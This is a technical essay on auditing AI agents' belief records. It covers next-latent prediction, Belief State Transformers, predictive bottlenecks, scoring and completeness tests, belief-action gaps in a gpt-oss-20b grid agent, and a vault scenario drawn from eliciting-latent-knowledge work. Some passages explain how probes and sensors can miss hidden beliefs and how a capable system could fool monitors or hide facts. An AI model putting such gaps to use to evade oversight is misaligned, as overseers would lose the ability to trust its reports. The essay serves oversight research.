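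For a belief record, transition consistency matters more than next-token consistency. The same backward argument works with the network's own probabilities in place of the true ones. If hₜ and the next token determine hₜ₊₁, then hₜ determines everything the network will predict, whether or not the predictions are correct. An overseer can estimate how far a network is from meeting this condition by measuring the dynamics model's error, without knowing the true process.

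The full training loss is

L = L(token) + λ₁ L(state) + λ₂ L(KL)

L(token) is the usual next-token loss. L(state) measures the difference between the predicted and actual hidden states, using a squared error for small differences and an absolute error for large ones. L(KL) measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the output head is applied to the predicted hidden state instead of the actual one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were usually 1. The dynamics model can run for several steps on its own output, with the loss averaged over the steps, but the theorem requires only one step.

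L(state) treats the actual hidden state as a fixed target, because otherwise the transformer could reduce the loss by making its hidden states easier to predict, and in the extreme case identical. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, most of the accuracy gain came from L(state). Accuracy was 33.1% with ordinary training, 38.2% with L(KL) added, 50.7% with L(state) added and 54.8% with both.

Teoh and colleagues tested what the networks had learned about Manhattan's street map, using 91 million random taxi routes written as sequences of turns. They compared ordinary next-token training with next-latent prediction and multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict each of the next several tokens.

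| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes despite frequent forced detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Same continuation after two routes to the same place | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Effective number of dimensions in the hidden state | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |

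The first row could not distinguish the models. The fourth row comes closest to testing minimality, because two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should lead to the same state. Next-latent prediction did best, but the model still continued the two routes differently in 29% of cases. This is consistent with the theorem, because a hidden state that stored the entire history would also meet both conditions. In practice, next-latent prediction encourages compactness but does not guarantee it, and on this task multi-token prediction reduced the number of dimensions almost as much.

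The dynamics model could also confuse an overseer. Teoh and colleagues trained on 12-token sequences and tested on 36-token ones in a task that requires tracking the order of five items as they are shuffled. The transformer failed on the longer sequences, while the dynamics model, running on its own output after the first token, was over 95% accurate. A record generated by the dynamics model would have shown a belief that the transformer had lost. The record should therefore come from the transformer's own hidden states, and the dynamics model should only check that each entry follows from the one before.

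### Predicting from both ends of a sequence

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) obtains a similar guarantee with a second encoder. The forward encoder summarizes the start of a sequence, and the backward encoder summarizes the end. The model uses both summaries to predict the first and last tokens of the gap between the start and the end. The training loss adds the two prediction losses over many choices of gap.

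If the model makes these predictions perfectly, the forward summary is a sufficient statistic, because the model can calculate the probability of any complete future without other information about the past. Given an empty ending, the model gives the probabilities of the last token of the sequence. Given a possible last token as the ending, it gives the probabilities of the token before it. Continuing back to the present and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the complete future.

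Hu and colleagues also prove that multi-token prediction gives no such guarantee. Suppose one history is followed by 00 or 11 and another by 01 or 10, with equal probability in each case. After either history, each of the next two tokens is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a model could predict each position correctly and still treat the histories alike. Predictions for separate positions don't determine the prediction of a test, which concerns a whole sequence.

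Hu and colleagues tested the Belief State Transformer on star graphs, in which several paths lead away from a central node. The model receives a list of connections, a start and a goal, and has to write out the correct path. Ordinary next-token training usually produces a model that picks a path at random, because after the first step each node has only one possible successor. The Belief State Transformer solved all three kinds of graph they tried, but without the backward encoder, or without the task of predicting the previous token, it guessed. Teoh and colleagues later used a harder setting, with a fixed set of 200,000 training examples, and found that the Belief State Transformer began to fail on graphs with seven paths. A model trained with next-latent prediction still solved nearly all of those graphs.

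The previous-token predictor could be useful to an overseer by itself. If every run in the training data ends with a token for "success" or "crash", then with an empty ending the model gives its probability of a crash from any point in the run, averaged over what it expects to happen in between. An ordinary transformer would have to generate many complete continuations to estimate this probability.

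### A policy that reads only a predictive summary

Kuo and colleagues built a neural network that, like the textbook POMDP agent, passes its policy a summary that an overseer can read. A recurrent encoder takes each observation, reward and previous action, and outputs a short list of numbers called the bottleneck. These numbers are the means and variances of a distribution over latent variables. The policy is a small network that receives only the bottleneck.

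The encoder learns from prediction alone. Two decoders read a sample mₜ from the bottleneck distribution and the chosen action aₜ, and predict the next observation and reward. At each step, training maximizes

log p(oₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) + log p(rₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) − 0.01 × KL(new distribution ‖ previous distribution)

The last term discourages the summary from changing more than the new evidence requires. Reward still trains the policy, but the training signal from the policy stops at the bottleneck, which removes one way that pursuing reward could distort the summary. When Kuo and colleagues let the signal through as an experiment, the summaries did not move closer to the ideal beliefs overall.

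They compared this agent with an ordinary meta-reinforcement learning agent on six classes of task, some with several versions. The ordinary agent's network was the same size and had a bottleneck but no decoders, and it was trained on reward alone. The table gives the bottleneck's state errors from state-machine simulation, multiplied by 100, with the ordinary agent first and the predictive agent second.

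| Task | What is hidden | Agent to belief | Belief to agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | How often each arm pays | 5.41 / 1.77 | 5.38 / 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit | Whether each arm is now in a good or bad phase | 0.19 / 0.21 | 2.38 / 1.09 |
| Tiger | Which of two doors has a tiger behind it | 0.08 / 0.31 | 8.04 / 2.92 |
| Dynamic Tiger | The same, but the tiger sometimes moves | 0.04 / 0.10 | 6.27 / 1.78 |
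| Oracle bandit | Which of ten arms pays best; an eleventh arm's payout reveals it | 6.45 / 0.08 | 51.29 / 2.33 |
| Latent goal cart | Which end of a track is the goal | 2.35 / 0.24 | 30.51 / 13.16 |

(The Tiger rows are for the easier versions, in which listening at the doors gives the right answer 80% of the time. The dynamic bandit row is for the version with two identical arms.)

The predictive agent's belief-to-agent error was lower in every row, so its bottleneck contained less information beyond the ideal belief. The agent-to-belief results were less consistent, and the ordinary agent's error was slightly lower on both Tiger tasks. An overseer who used only a probe might have preferred the ordinary agent on those tasks. The belief-to-agent errors depend on the scale of each network's activations, so the direction of the difference is more informative than the exact ratios.

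Both agents earned close to the best possible reward on most tasks, but only the predictive agent did so on the oracle bandit and the hardest version of Dynamic Tiger. In the oracle bandit, the ordinary agent learned to pull the informative arm first but didn't consistently use what it revealed.

The decoders also make this design easier to audit. An overseer can give them the current bottleneck and any action, including one the agent won't take, and read off the predicted observation and reward. This produces a list of one-step test predictions, computed from the same numbers that the policy takes as input.

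However, the bottleneck may not be a complete record. It is only an output of the recurrent state, which the encoder updates at each step, so the encoder can retain information that is missing from the current bottleneck and include it in a later one. The recurrent state held much more than the ideal belief. In the two-armed bandit, its belief-to-agent error was 21.37 for the predictive agent and 11.43 for the ordinary one. The policy can't use this extra information until it reaches the bottleneck, so the bottleneck contains all the information the policy uses to choose the current action, but it may not be enough to explain the next belief.

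The bottleneck also has to be large enough. On the oracle bandit, bottlenecks of one or two dimensions led to poor rewards and poor summaries, while larger ones, up to 32 dimensions, worked about equally well. A developer who doesn't know how complex the beliefs need to be should therefore choose a large one.

### Whether the beliefs become easier to read

A small 2026 experiment by a single author tested directly, in a toy setting, whether a monitor could read a particular fact more easily, which none of the experiments above did. The author trained transformers to navigate a grid in which they saw only nearby walls and their own moves, so they had to work out their position from the history, then froze each network and trained a linear probe to decode its position.

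The probe's accuracy was about 0.71 with ordinary next-token training and about 0.95 with objectives that predict further ahead. A nonlinear probe could not recover the position from the ordinary network either, which suggests the final hidden state lacked the information. The gap widened in networks four times larger.

Next-latent prediction did no better than two forms of multi-token prediction. It produced a much more compressed representation, but this did not reduce the number of dimensions the monitor needed or make the monitor more robust. The objective with the most spread-out representation allowed the monitor with the fewest dimensions. This makes sense because a monitor needs only the directions that encode one fact, regardless of how many others the network uses. A developer who wants a readable record should therefore measure readability directly rather than infer it from compactness.

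The result is encouraging but comes from one artificial world with known positions. The probe was also trained on the agent's true position, which can differ from where the agent believes it is. The author points out that the method offers no protection if a model has an incentive to hide a fact.

### Choosing a training method

The training methods differ more in the compute they need than in what they guarantee. Teoh and colleagues measured training speed on language models with about 1.3 billion parameters. Ordinary training and one-step next-latent prediction both ran at 3.09 steps per second, while next-latent prediction eight steps ahead ran at 1.73. The Belief State Transformer ran at 0.89, even using only 10% of the possible pairs of beginnings and endings, and it needed nearly twice as many parameters during training.

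| Method | Sufficiency | Compactness | Readability | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for competence alone | Choices reveal the dynamics if the agent can achieve deep enough goals | None required | No labeled summary | None in training, but many queries afterwards |
| Next-latent prediction | Proved for an ideal model | Improved in tests | Better in one toy experiment | Little for one-step prediction |
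| Belief State Transformer | Proved for an ideal model | Fixed-size summary, possibly redundant | Can forecast the end of a run directly | Over three times slower to train |
| Predictive bottleneck | Close to ideal on small tasks, no proof | Good in the bottleneck, poor in the recurrent state | Decoders give one-step predictions | 30–40% more training time |

Next-latent prediction may also make a model's ordinary predictions slightly worse. After training on 100 billion tokens of web text, the version that predicted two steps ahead had a perplexity of 10.88, compared with 10.52 for ordinary training. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. The two-step version's average score on standard benchmarks was slightly higher, though, at 59.2 compared with 58.8. The dynamics model's error also rose near the end of training. Teoh and colleagues could not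 identify the cause, but they suggest that the scale of the hidden states may have changed, so an overseer who tracks this error should also track its effect on predictions.

The predictive bottleneck is the best starting point for an agent that has to keep an auditable record, because the policy must read the summary. Its main weakness is the encoder's extra memory, which next-latent prediction might address. A developer could train the agent so that the old bottleneck, the action and the new observation are enough to predict the new bottleneck. If the remaining error were small, each entry in the record would explain both the current action and the next entry. Kuo and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would need testing on agents that have much more to remember than theirs.

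## How to test that the record is complete and that the agent acts on it

A predictive bottleneck, or a probe fitted to an ordinary network, gives the overseer numbers. Before relying on them, the overseer has to check that they match events, that they leave out nothing the agent's predictions depend on, and that the agent acts on them. It makes sense to check in that order, because a test of the agent's actions starts from the recorded beliefs.

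### Accuracy: scoring entries against outcomes

Suppose the record gives a probability of 0.74 that the baby will cry, and the baby stays quiet. That one outcome doesn't show that the entry was wrong, so the overseer has to score many entries together. A scoring rule gives each entry a penalty based on its stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if stating the true probability always gives the lowest expected penalty.

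The squared error is proper. It is the squared difference between the entry and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the test succeeded and 0 if it didn't. If the entry is p and the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the entry, so the best entry is p = q. The absolute error isn't proper. When the true probability is 0.74, an entry of 0.74 has an expected absolute error of 0.38, and an entry of 1 has 0.26, so an overseer who used it would prefer records that exaggerate. The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also proper. Its penalty is infinite when an outcome with a recorded probability of 0 occurs.

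Even a perfect record has a positive penalty because of the q(1 − q) term. *Learning Predictive State Representations* (Singh, Littman and colleagues, 2003) avoided this by comparing predictions with the true probabilities, which were known because the systems were simulated. An overseer usually doesn't know the true probabilities, but can check calibration instead. In a calibrated record, when an entry is about 0.74, its test succeeds about 74% of the time. Over 100 such occasions, the observed share would typically differ from 74% by about 4 percentage points through chance alone, so a share of 50% would be a clear failure.

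A failed test doesn't show whether the record or the agent is at fault. For the agent that wrongly expects sated babies to cry half the time, a faithful record would contain 0.62 after a quiet step instead of the correct 0.30, and would score badly. If the agent can output its own predictions, the overseer should compare the record with those too. If the record matches the agent's predictions but not what happened, the record is faithful and the error is in the agent's beliefs.

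A record can use the right core tests and still contain inaccurate predictions. In the 2003 experiments, Singh and colleagues chose tests whose true predictions would be a sufficient statistic, then learned the update rules from ten million steps of simulated experience. The average squared error in the predicted probabilities of the next observation was 0.000006 for a two-test record of the Tiger problem but 0.17 for a 58-test record of a robot in a hallway.

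### Why the agent's own choices bias the score

The overseer can score a test only if the agent takes the actions in the test, so long tests are especially hard to score. An agent that chooses at random between two actions carries out a given four-action test once in 16 attempts on average. If it chooses among 12 actions, it carries out even a given two-action test only once in 144 attempts.

One remedy is to have the agent pick a test at random, carry out all of the test's actions and then pick another. Singh and colleagues compared this method on eight problems with choosing each action at random. The learned predictions were slightly to moderately better on five and worse on three, so running whole tests did not consistently make the predictions worse. An overseer could run tests this way in a sandbox, where unhelpful actions do no harm.

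Ordinary operation also biases simple counts, as it did for the minder who always fed a crying baby. The overseer can correct this bias using the probabilities of the agent's choices. Suppose the overseer wants to score the probability the record gives to two quiet steps in a row if the minder ignores the baby twice. The baby is equally likely to be hungry or not at the start, and the correct probability is 0.36. The minder ignores the baby on the first step. If the baby cries, the minder ignores it again with probability 0.1 and otherwise feeds it. If the baby is quiet, the minder ignores it again with probability 0.9.

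Of 1,000 runs, about 515 begin with a quiet step and 485 with a cry. The minder ignores the baby a second time in about 464 of the runs that begin with a quiet step and 49 of those that begin with a cry. About 322 of these 512 runs contain two quiet steps, so simple counting gives 0.63. Checking against that figure would make a correct record appear badly wrong and a record containing 0.63 appear perfect.

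The correction divides each run's count by the probability that the agent would take the test's later actions, given what it had seen by then. Each run that began with a quiet step now counts 1/0.9 times, and each run that began with a cry counts ten times. The weighted total is 358 successes out of 1,000, or 0.36. Singh and colleagues use these importance weights in their learning rule and point out that one-step tests don't need them.

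The weights require a log of the agent's action probabilities. An overseer without one can estimate each step separately and multiply the results. The baby is quiet in 51.5% of first steps, and in 69.5% of the second steps that follow a quiet one, which again gives 0.36. This second method assumes that the agent's choices depend only on what is in the log. If the minder can see the baby's face and the log contains only sounds, the decision to ignore a cry is itself evidence about hunger, and multiplying the separate estimates gives a biased result. Weighting avoids this bias, provided it uses the minder's true probability for each action, given everything the minder saw, and these probabilities are above zero. (Bowling, McCracken and colleagues (2006), in *Learning Predictive State Representations Using Non-Blind Policies*, deal with learning from agents that choose actions in response to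 observations.)

However, weighting can't create evidence that the log lacks. In the example, an estimate of how often a baby cries twice when ignored twice would be based on only 49 runs, each counted ten times. If the minder always fed a crying baby, the log would contain no such runs.

### Completeness: whether the history still helps

A record can pass the accuracy test and still leave out something important. In the float/reset system of Littman and colleagues, each float moves a hidden position at random and each reset returns it to the right-hand end. Suppose the record keeps only the probability that a reset would produce a 1. This probability is 0.5 after either one float or two. Both entries are correct, so repeated resets would never reveal an error.

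The difference appears only after another float, when the probability that a reset shows 1 is 0.5 if the agent had floated once before and 0.375 if it had floated twice. Someone who had only the record couldn't tell which applied. If the two histories were equally common, their best prediction for "float, then reset and see 1" would be the average, 0.4375. This prediction would also be calibrated, since a 1 would follow 43.75% of the time. A calibration test therefore can't detect that the record has merged two histories with different futures.

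To find the fault, the overseer has to compare histories that have the same record. Here that means resetting, floating once or twice, and then running "float, reset" in each case. The number of trials needed for each history is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.625) ÷ (0.5 − 0.375)² ≈ 243

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling the histories apart therefore takes roughly 240 trials of each, or about 1,700 steps in total if the overseer schedules the actions. An agent that chose between floating and resetting at random would need about 7,800 steps to produce enough examples. The record also merges three floats with four, although the next probabilities are 0.375 and 0.3125. Detecting that difference takes about 900 trials per history.

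These numbers apply when the overseer can observe only outcomes. If the agent outputs probabilities, the overseer can ask for its prediction after each history and compare 0.5 with 0.375 directly. Testing against predictions is also closer to what an audit needs, because the record should keep whatever the agent's predictions depend on. For the gambler who believes in streaks, a blank record passes a completeness test against the coin's tosses but fails one against the gambler's predictions.

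Most agents have too many histories to compare pair by pair. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, state the general condition in terms of information. Given the actions, a sufficient summary has as much information about future observations as the complete history does. An overseer can test this by training one model to predict the future from the record and another to predict it from the record and the history together. If the models are good enough, the difference between their average log scores on new runs estimates how much information the record has lost. (The same procedure works with the agent's own predictions as the target.)

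When one and two floats are equally common, the float/reset record loses only about 0.011 bits on each "float, then reset" prediction, which can look negligible. An overseer should therefore check the average loss and also look for groups of histories where the loss is large. A measured loss of zero is reliable only if the model given the history can use the information in it. With a model that can't count floats, the measured loss for this record would be zero.

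Lengthening the record doesn't always solve the problem. Singh and colleagues describe a system with two positions and three actions. One action moves the system to the left position and another moves it to the right, and each produces a 1 only if the position changes. The third action does nothing and produces a 0, and the agent takes it half the time. A record of only the last step had an average squared error of 0.125. The error fell to 0.0625 with two steps and 0.0312 with three, but it could never reach zero, because a run of the third action can fill a record of any fixed length. A predictive record learned from 1,000 steps had a median error of 0.00000004.

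### Comparing histories that lead to the same state

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) applies this kind of comparison to trained transformers. It first explains why a model can do well on the usual test, which checks whether its next step is legal, with almost no information about the true state. Suppose Connect Four had seven columns and 1,000 rows, and was played until the board was full. A model that always gave each column a probability of 1/7 would have no information about the board, but its next move would be legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

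Their alternative has two parts. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible after only one of them. A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 0.01.

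They trained transformers on Manhattan taxi routes, the dataset that Teoh and colleagues later used. Some models learned from the shortest routes between two places, some from slightly altered versions of those routes, and some from random walks.

| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
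|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Altered shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A probe could read the taxi's location almost perfectly from the random-walk model in the last row, so a record of the location and destination would be accurate. But for half of the pairs, the model's predictions also depended on how the taxi had got there, which the record would omit. The omission seemed to do little harm with a few detours, but when three quarters of the turns were random detours, the share of valid routes fell to 74%.

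Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello and in seating puzzles. Two Othello models, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games, did about equally well on legal moves and probes, but only the synthetic-game model usually treated different openings alike when they led to the same board. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle they gave it, but its compression score was 0.21.

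These results are about 2024 models, and some of the incoherence came from short training. Teoh and colleagues trained on the same random walks for six passes through the data rather than one, because performance hadn't settled after the first. A model trained the ordinary way then scored 0.65 on a related compression test, and the street map reconstructed from their best model had sparse, mostly local errors. However, good routes still didn't guarantee a coherent state. Another of their models, trained to predict several tokens ahead with an objective called JTP, produced valid routes 97.1% of the time but scored only 0.32 on the compression test.

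Later results also depend on how researchers measure compression. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training on several future tokens improved compression on the taxi task, while Teoh and colleagues found almost no difference. The 2026 measure counts how many continuations generated after one route remain plausible after the other. Teoh and colleagues required the two continuations to be identical, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

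Testing random pairs of histories can also miss rare failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) instead uses adversarial sequences to check whether a model ever generates an invalid step. An overseer could similarly search for two histories that have the same record but lead the agent to very different predictions. One such pair would prove the record incomplete, regardless of the average score.

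In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which histories a network treats as the same state when it learns something new. They repeatedly fine-tuned each network on a small dataset in which every true state had a random label of 0 or 1. A network that generalizes from the true state should give the same label to new histories that share a state, and often different labels to histories that don't.

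On Othello, a transformer's score for treating equal boards alike was 0.708 without training on games and 0.703 after it. Its score for separating different boards fell from 0.843 to 0.624. The networks tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the boards they drew were often wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves. The float/reset record merges histories in the same way, since two histories look alike there because they match on the next step.

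They also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, but after it was fine-tuned to predict gravitational forces, its predictions followed a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. Fine-tuning changes the network, so these results are evidence of what it learns easily rather than what it believed during a particular run. Still, they are a reason not to assume that good predictions come from the variables a physicist, or an overseer, would have written in the record.

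### Use: whether actions follow the recorded beliefs

An agent may keep an accurate and complete record of its beliefs but choose its actions on some other basis. To test for this, the overseer needs to know what the agent would do if it acted on the recorded belief, and that depends on what the agent wants. A minder who records a 0.91 probability that the baby is hungry and doesn't feed it may be ignoring that belief, or may just think feeding is too much trouble.

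*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, from October 2026, estimates both an agent's beliefs and its wants. The agent, OpenAI's open language model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid drawn as text. At every step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier steps. It reasoned in writing and then moved left, right, up or down. The data cover 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

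The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They combined the results into a probability for each of the 142 possible states. They did this once at the end of the prompt and once at the end of the written reasoning. For the earlier measurement, they made the model choose an action without reasoning.

They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the agent's values from its choices. Their model gives each state a value g and assumes that the agent is more likely to choose actions that lead to higher-valued states. They fitted the model separately to the choices the agent made before and after reasoning.

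For a state s and an action a, let g(s, a) be the value of the state that the action leads to. The expected regret of the chosen action is the value it gives up compared with the best action in each possible state, averaged over the belief. It splits exactly into two parts:

Belief–action gap = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

Value of knowing the state = E[max over a′ of g(s, a′)] − max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)]

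Here E is the average over the recorded belief, a is the chosen action and a′ ranges over all four actions. The belief–action gap is the loss from not taking the best action under that belief. The value of knowing the state is the loss that remains even if the agent takes that best action, because it is uncertain where it is.

In an example constructed for the paper, the agent might be in any of nine positions. Moving right has an expected value of 2.47, and moving up, the best single choice, has 3.95. An agent that could find out its position before choosing would expect 5.34. The gap between moving right and moving up is 1.48, the value of knowing the state is 1.39, and the total regret for moving right is their sum, 2.87.

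The table shows the averages before and after reasoning. The right-hand column covers 762 decisions in states that the probes hadn't seen in training. Entropy measures how spread out the belief is.

| Measure | All decisions | Decisions in states new to the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 → 0.582 | 0.700 → 0.670 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.316 → 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 → 0.314 | 0.384 → 0.472 |
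| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 → 2.085 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

The gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after reasoning, so the agent's actions agreed better with its decoded beliefs. But those beliefs became less precise. In new states, the probe's accuracy on the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after, and its accuracy to within one square fell from 95.5% to 60.8%. Accuracy for the key and the door fell from 100% to about 89%. The better agreement therefore didn't come from more precise beliefs about the grid, at least not any that these probes could decode.

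Some of the fall in the gap may come from how it is measured. If a belief is spread over many positions, moving right helps in some and hurts in others, so the four actions have similar expected values and almost any choice looks reasonable. The separately fitted value models may also differ in scale. An overseer could check this by calculating the gap for randomly chosen actions under the same beliefs and values. If that gap shrinks just as much, the agent isn't necessarily following its beliefs more closely.

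### Why finding a belief doesn't show that the agent uses it

The agent's position was written in the prompt, so a probe could find it in the network's activations even if the network only carried that text forward and didn't use it to choose a move. More generally, Vafa and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that many different descriptions of a state may be readable from the same activations. A probe can't show which of them the network relies on.

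In the grid-world study, the agent did not always act on information it could report. In three cases it walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it had correctly answered that the way was blocked. The researchers also forced the model to choose an action at many points during its reasoning and found 682 changes in the preferred action. Only 14 of these coincided with a change in the correctness of any of six reported facts about the grid. In 161 cases the preference changed from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six reports stayed correct throughout.

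The preferred action usually settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also contained an explicit decision, the preference had almost always settled before it, typically 523 tokens earlier. Using the written decision to date the choice would therefore put the choice too late in the record.

Researchers have to change something to find out what the action depends on, and changing the text had a large effect. When the model received the start of its reasoning from a different decision, it gave the action from that decision a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action for the actual grid. Adding one sentence that endorsed the second-choice action made the model switch to it every time when the model's probability for the action it would eventually take was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or higher. Adding a neutral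 sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

Changing activations had much less effect. A probe on the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning could predict how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Pushing these activations in a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended action, while replacing all the activations in the 12-token window produced it in 20.8% of cases.

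*The belief-action gap in language model agents* does not conclude that the model ignores this information, because the edits covered only some layers and directions. The edits also targeted the choice of action, not the belief about position. Belief patching would test a belief record more directly, and it nearly always worked on the small networks of Ehrlich and colleagues. The overseer would replace "the agent is left of the door" with "the agent is right of the door" inside the network and see whether the agent turned around.

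### Other explanations for a gap

A large belief–action gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the record is unfaithful, because the agent may follow its beliefs perfectly while the probe misreads them. On 15 states where the researchers could compare methods, the model's own answers about whether the neighboring squares were blocked were always correct. A probe on the activations from before the reasoning was right about the left square only 73% of the time. The model gave its answers in a separate run, so they don't prove what it believed when it acted, but a disagreement this large is a reason to improve the probe before blaming the agent.

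The estimated values may be wrong instead. The value model predicted 45.2% of the agent's actions in new states after reasoning but only 29.2% before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four actions. Because these predictions are so weak, an action that looks inconsistent with the agent's belief may be consistent with a preference that the model missed. The overseer can reduce this problem by testing the agent on tasks where the stakes are explicit and one action is clearly best under each belief.

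Finally, the record and the values may both be right, but the agent may still fail to act on them. It might choose at random among its options, as this one partly did, or make a slip like walking into a wall it has just reported. Repeating the decision many times would distinguish occasional slips from a stable preference. If the gap between the record and the action remains with a better probe, known stakes and repeated choices, and patching the recorded belief doesn't change the action, the agent is most likely acting on something outside the record.

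Combining methods that can fail separately makes such checks harder to pass by accident. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), for example, pairs linear probes for facts about the state with a test of whether the model's token probabilities separate valid actions from invalid ones. A model trained only on valid plans might pass either test and fail the other.

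### When the agent acts on a belief that should have changed

An agent can also fail by acting on an outdated belief. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied language model agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. An agent looking for a knife might see one on the table and keep searching.

They measured beliefs by adding a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key is in the box, to the history. They took the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", then subtracted the same difference for the question without the history. This removes the model's tendency to answer yes or no to that question regardless of the history.

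Wang and colleagues applied this to 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had ignored a new observation. Before the action that led to the observation, the agents had no strong belief either way. After the action but before its result, they formed a strong and wrong expectation. The observation then moved the belief only slightly toward the truth, and on average the belief stayed wrong. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. 95% of the cases persisted when the agent saw only the last two turns, so the agents weren't simply losing the observation in a long history.

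When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the history, the measured belief became correct and the agents completed more tasks. This suggests that the agents could act well once they had the right belief. But it is weaker evidence than a patch inside the network, because the added text could have improved the action directly rather than through the measured belief.

In a separate check on 100 cases, the belief measurement matched 96% of the "no" beliefs and 92% of the "yes" beliefs in the agents' next written thoughts. But in the 100 inertia cases, the written reasoning was already wrong, so we would expect a measure that tracks the reasoning to be wrong too. An overseer can learn from these results how such failures develop, but not how common they are.

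The researchers also had agents write down what they expected, compare it with what they saw, and update a written belief. This raised success rates in all their main comparisons, with the largest gains in agents trained to do it. One 3-billion-parameter agent trained by reinforcement learning improved from 52.8% to 70.8% on unfamiliar science tasks.

An agent that keeps searching for a knife it has already seen may have no belief–action gap, because searching is the right action if it believes the knife is still missing. It would then pass the use test. The accuracy test would catch the mistaken belief if the record included a prediction such as "look at the table, see a knife" and the agent looked again.

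## What the record can say about facts the overseer cannot observe

An overseer who doubts an agent's belief about a knife can check by looking at the table. The overseer cannot check some of the most important facts this way, and a record made of predicted observations may contain nothing about them. This is the most serious objection to using a predictive state as a belief record.

### A vault with looped footage

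Suppose an agent guards a gem in a vault, using a camera and a microphone. An intruder cuts the microphone and replaces the live picture with a loop that shows the gem. The agent notices the loop, so it expects to keep seeing the gem on screen whatever happens in the vault. In one run, the agent heard nothing unusual beforehand and gives a probability of 0.9 that the gem is still there. In another, it heard drilling and gives 0.1.

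| Test | After a quiet night | After drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, see the gem on camera | 1 | 1 |
| Wait twice, see the gem on camera both times | 1 | 1 |
| Open the vault and look, see the gem | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A record that contains only camera tests is the same in both runs, although the agent's beliefs are almost opposite. Longer camera tests don't help, because the agent is certain of their results too.

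The record cannot show how an agent divides probability between two hidden states if every recorded test has the same probability of success in both, as the camera tests do in "gem present, loop playing" and "gem gone, loop playing". Such states have identical outcome vectors, which were used earlier to find core tests, so each entry in the record depends on the two states only through their combined probability. The agent could move all of that probability from one state to the other without changing the record.

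Baisero and Amato's condition for rewards also applies to questions about hidden facts. Let q(s) be 1 in states where the gem is present and 0 elsewhere. The overseer can use the record to compute the agent's probability that the gem is present if q is a weighted sum of the recorded tests' outcome vectors, plus a constant. If q is not such a sum, and the agent could hold any belief over the states, then there are two beliefs that produce the same record but give different probabilities that the gem is present.

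A record can meet this condition and still be useless in practice. Suppose the picture flickers with probability 0.51 if the gem is present and 0.50 if it is gone. The entry for "wait, see a flicker" would be 0.509 if the agent's belief that the gem is present is 0.9, and 0.501 if it is 0.1. An overseer with the exact numbers could recover these beliefs, but an error of 0.004 in an entry would shift the recovered belief by 0.4.

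### Adding tests, and where that stops working

One reply is to record the third test. Opening the vault is a possible action, so the system-dynamics matrix already has a column for it, and a full set of core tests would keep the distinction. The entry is informative even if the vault stays closed, because it contains the agent's prediction of what opening it would reveal. To score such entries, the overseer needs someone to open the vault occasionally, preferably on randomly chosen nights.

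However, a thief who leaves a convincing fake would defeat the test "open the vault and look", so the overseer would need a test in which a jeweler examines the stone. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) discuss the similar reply of installing more cameras and sensors. They think independent sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every sensor. They also consider it dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the gem from their own AI.

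A belief record is slightly easier to extend, because adding a test requires only another prediction from the agent. But the agent has to be able to make that prediction, and a network trained only to predict camera images has no output for "a jeweler finds a real diamond".
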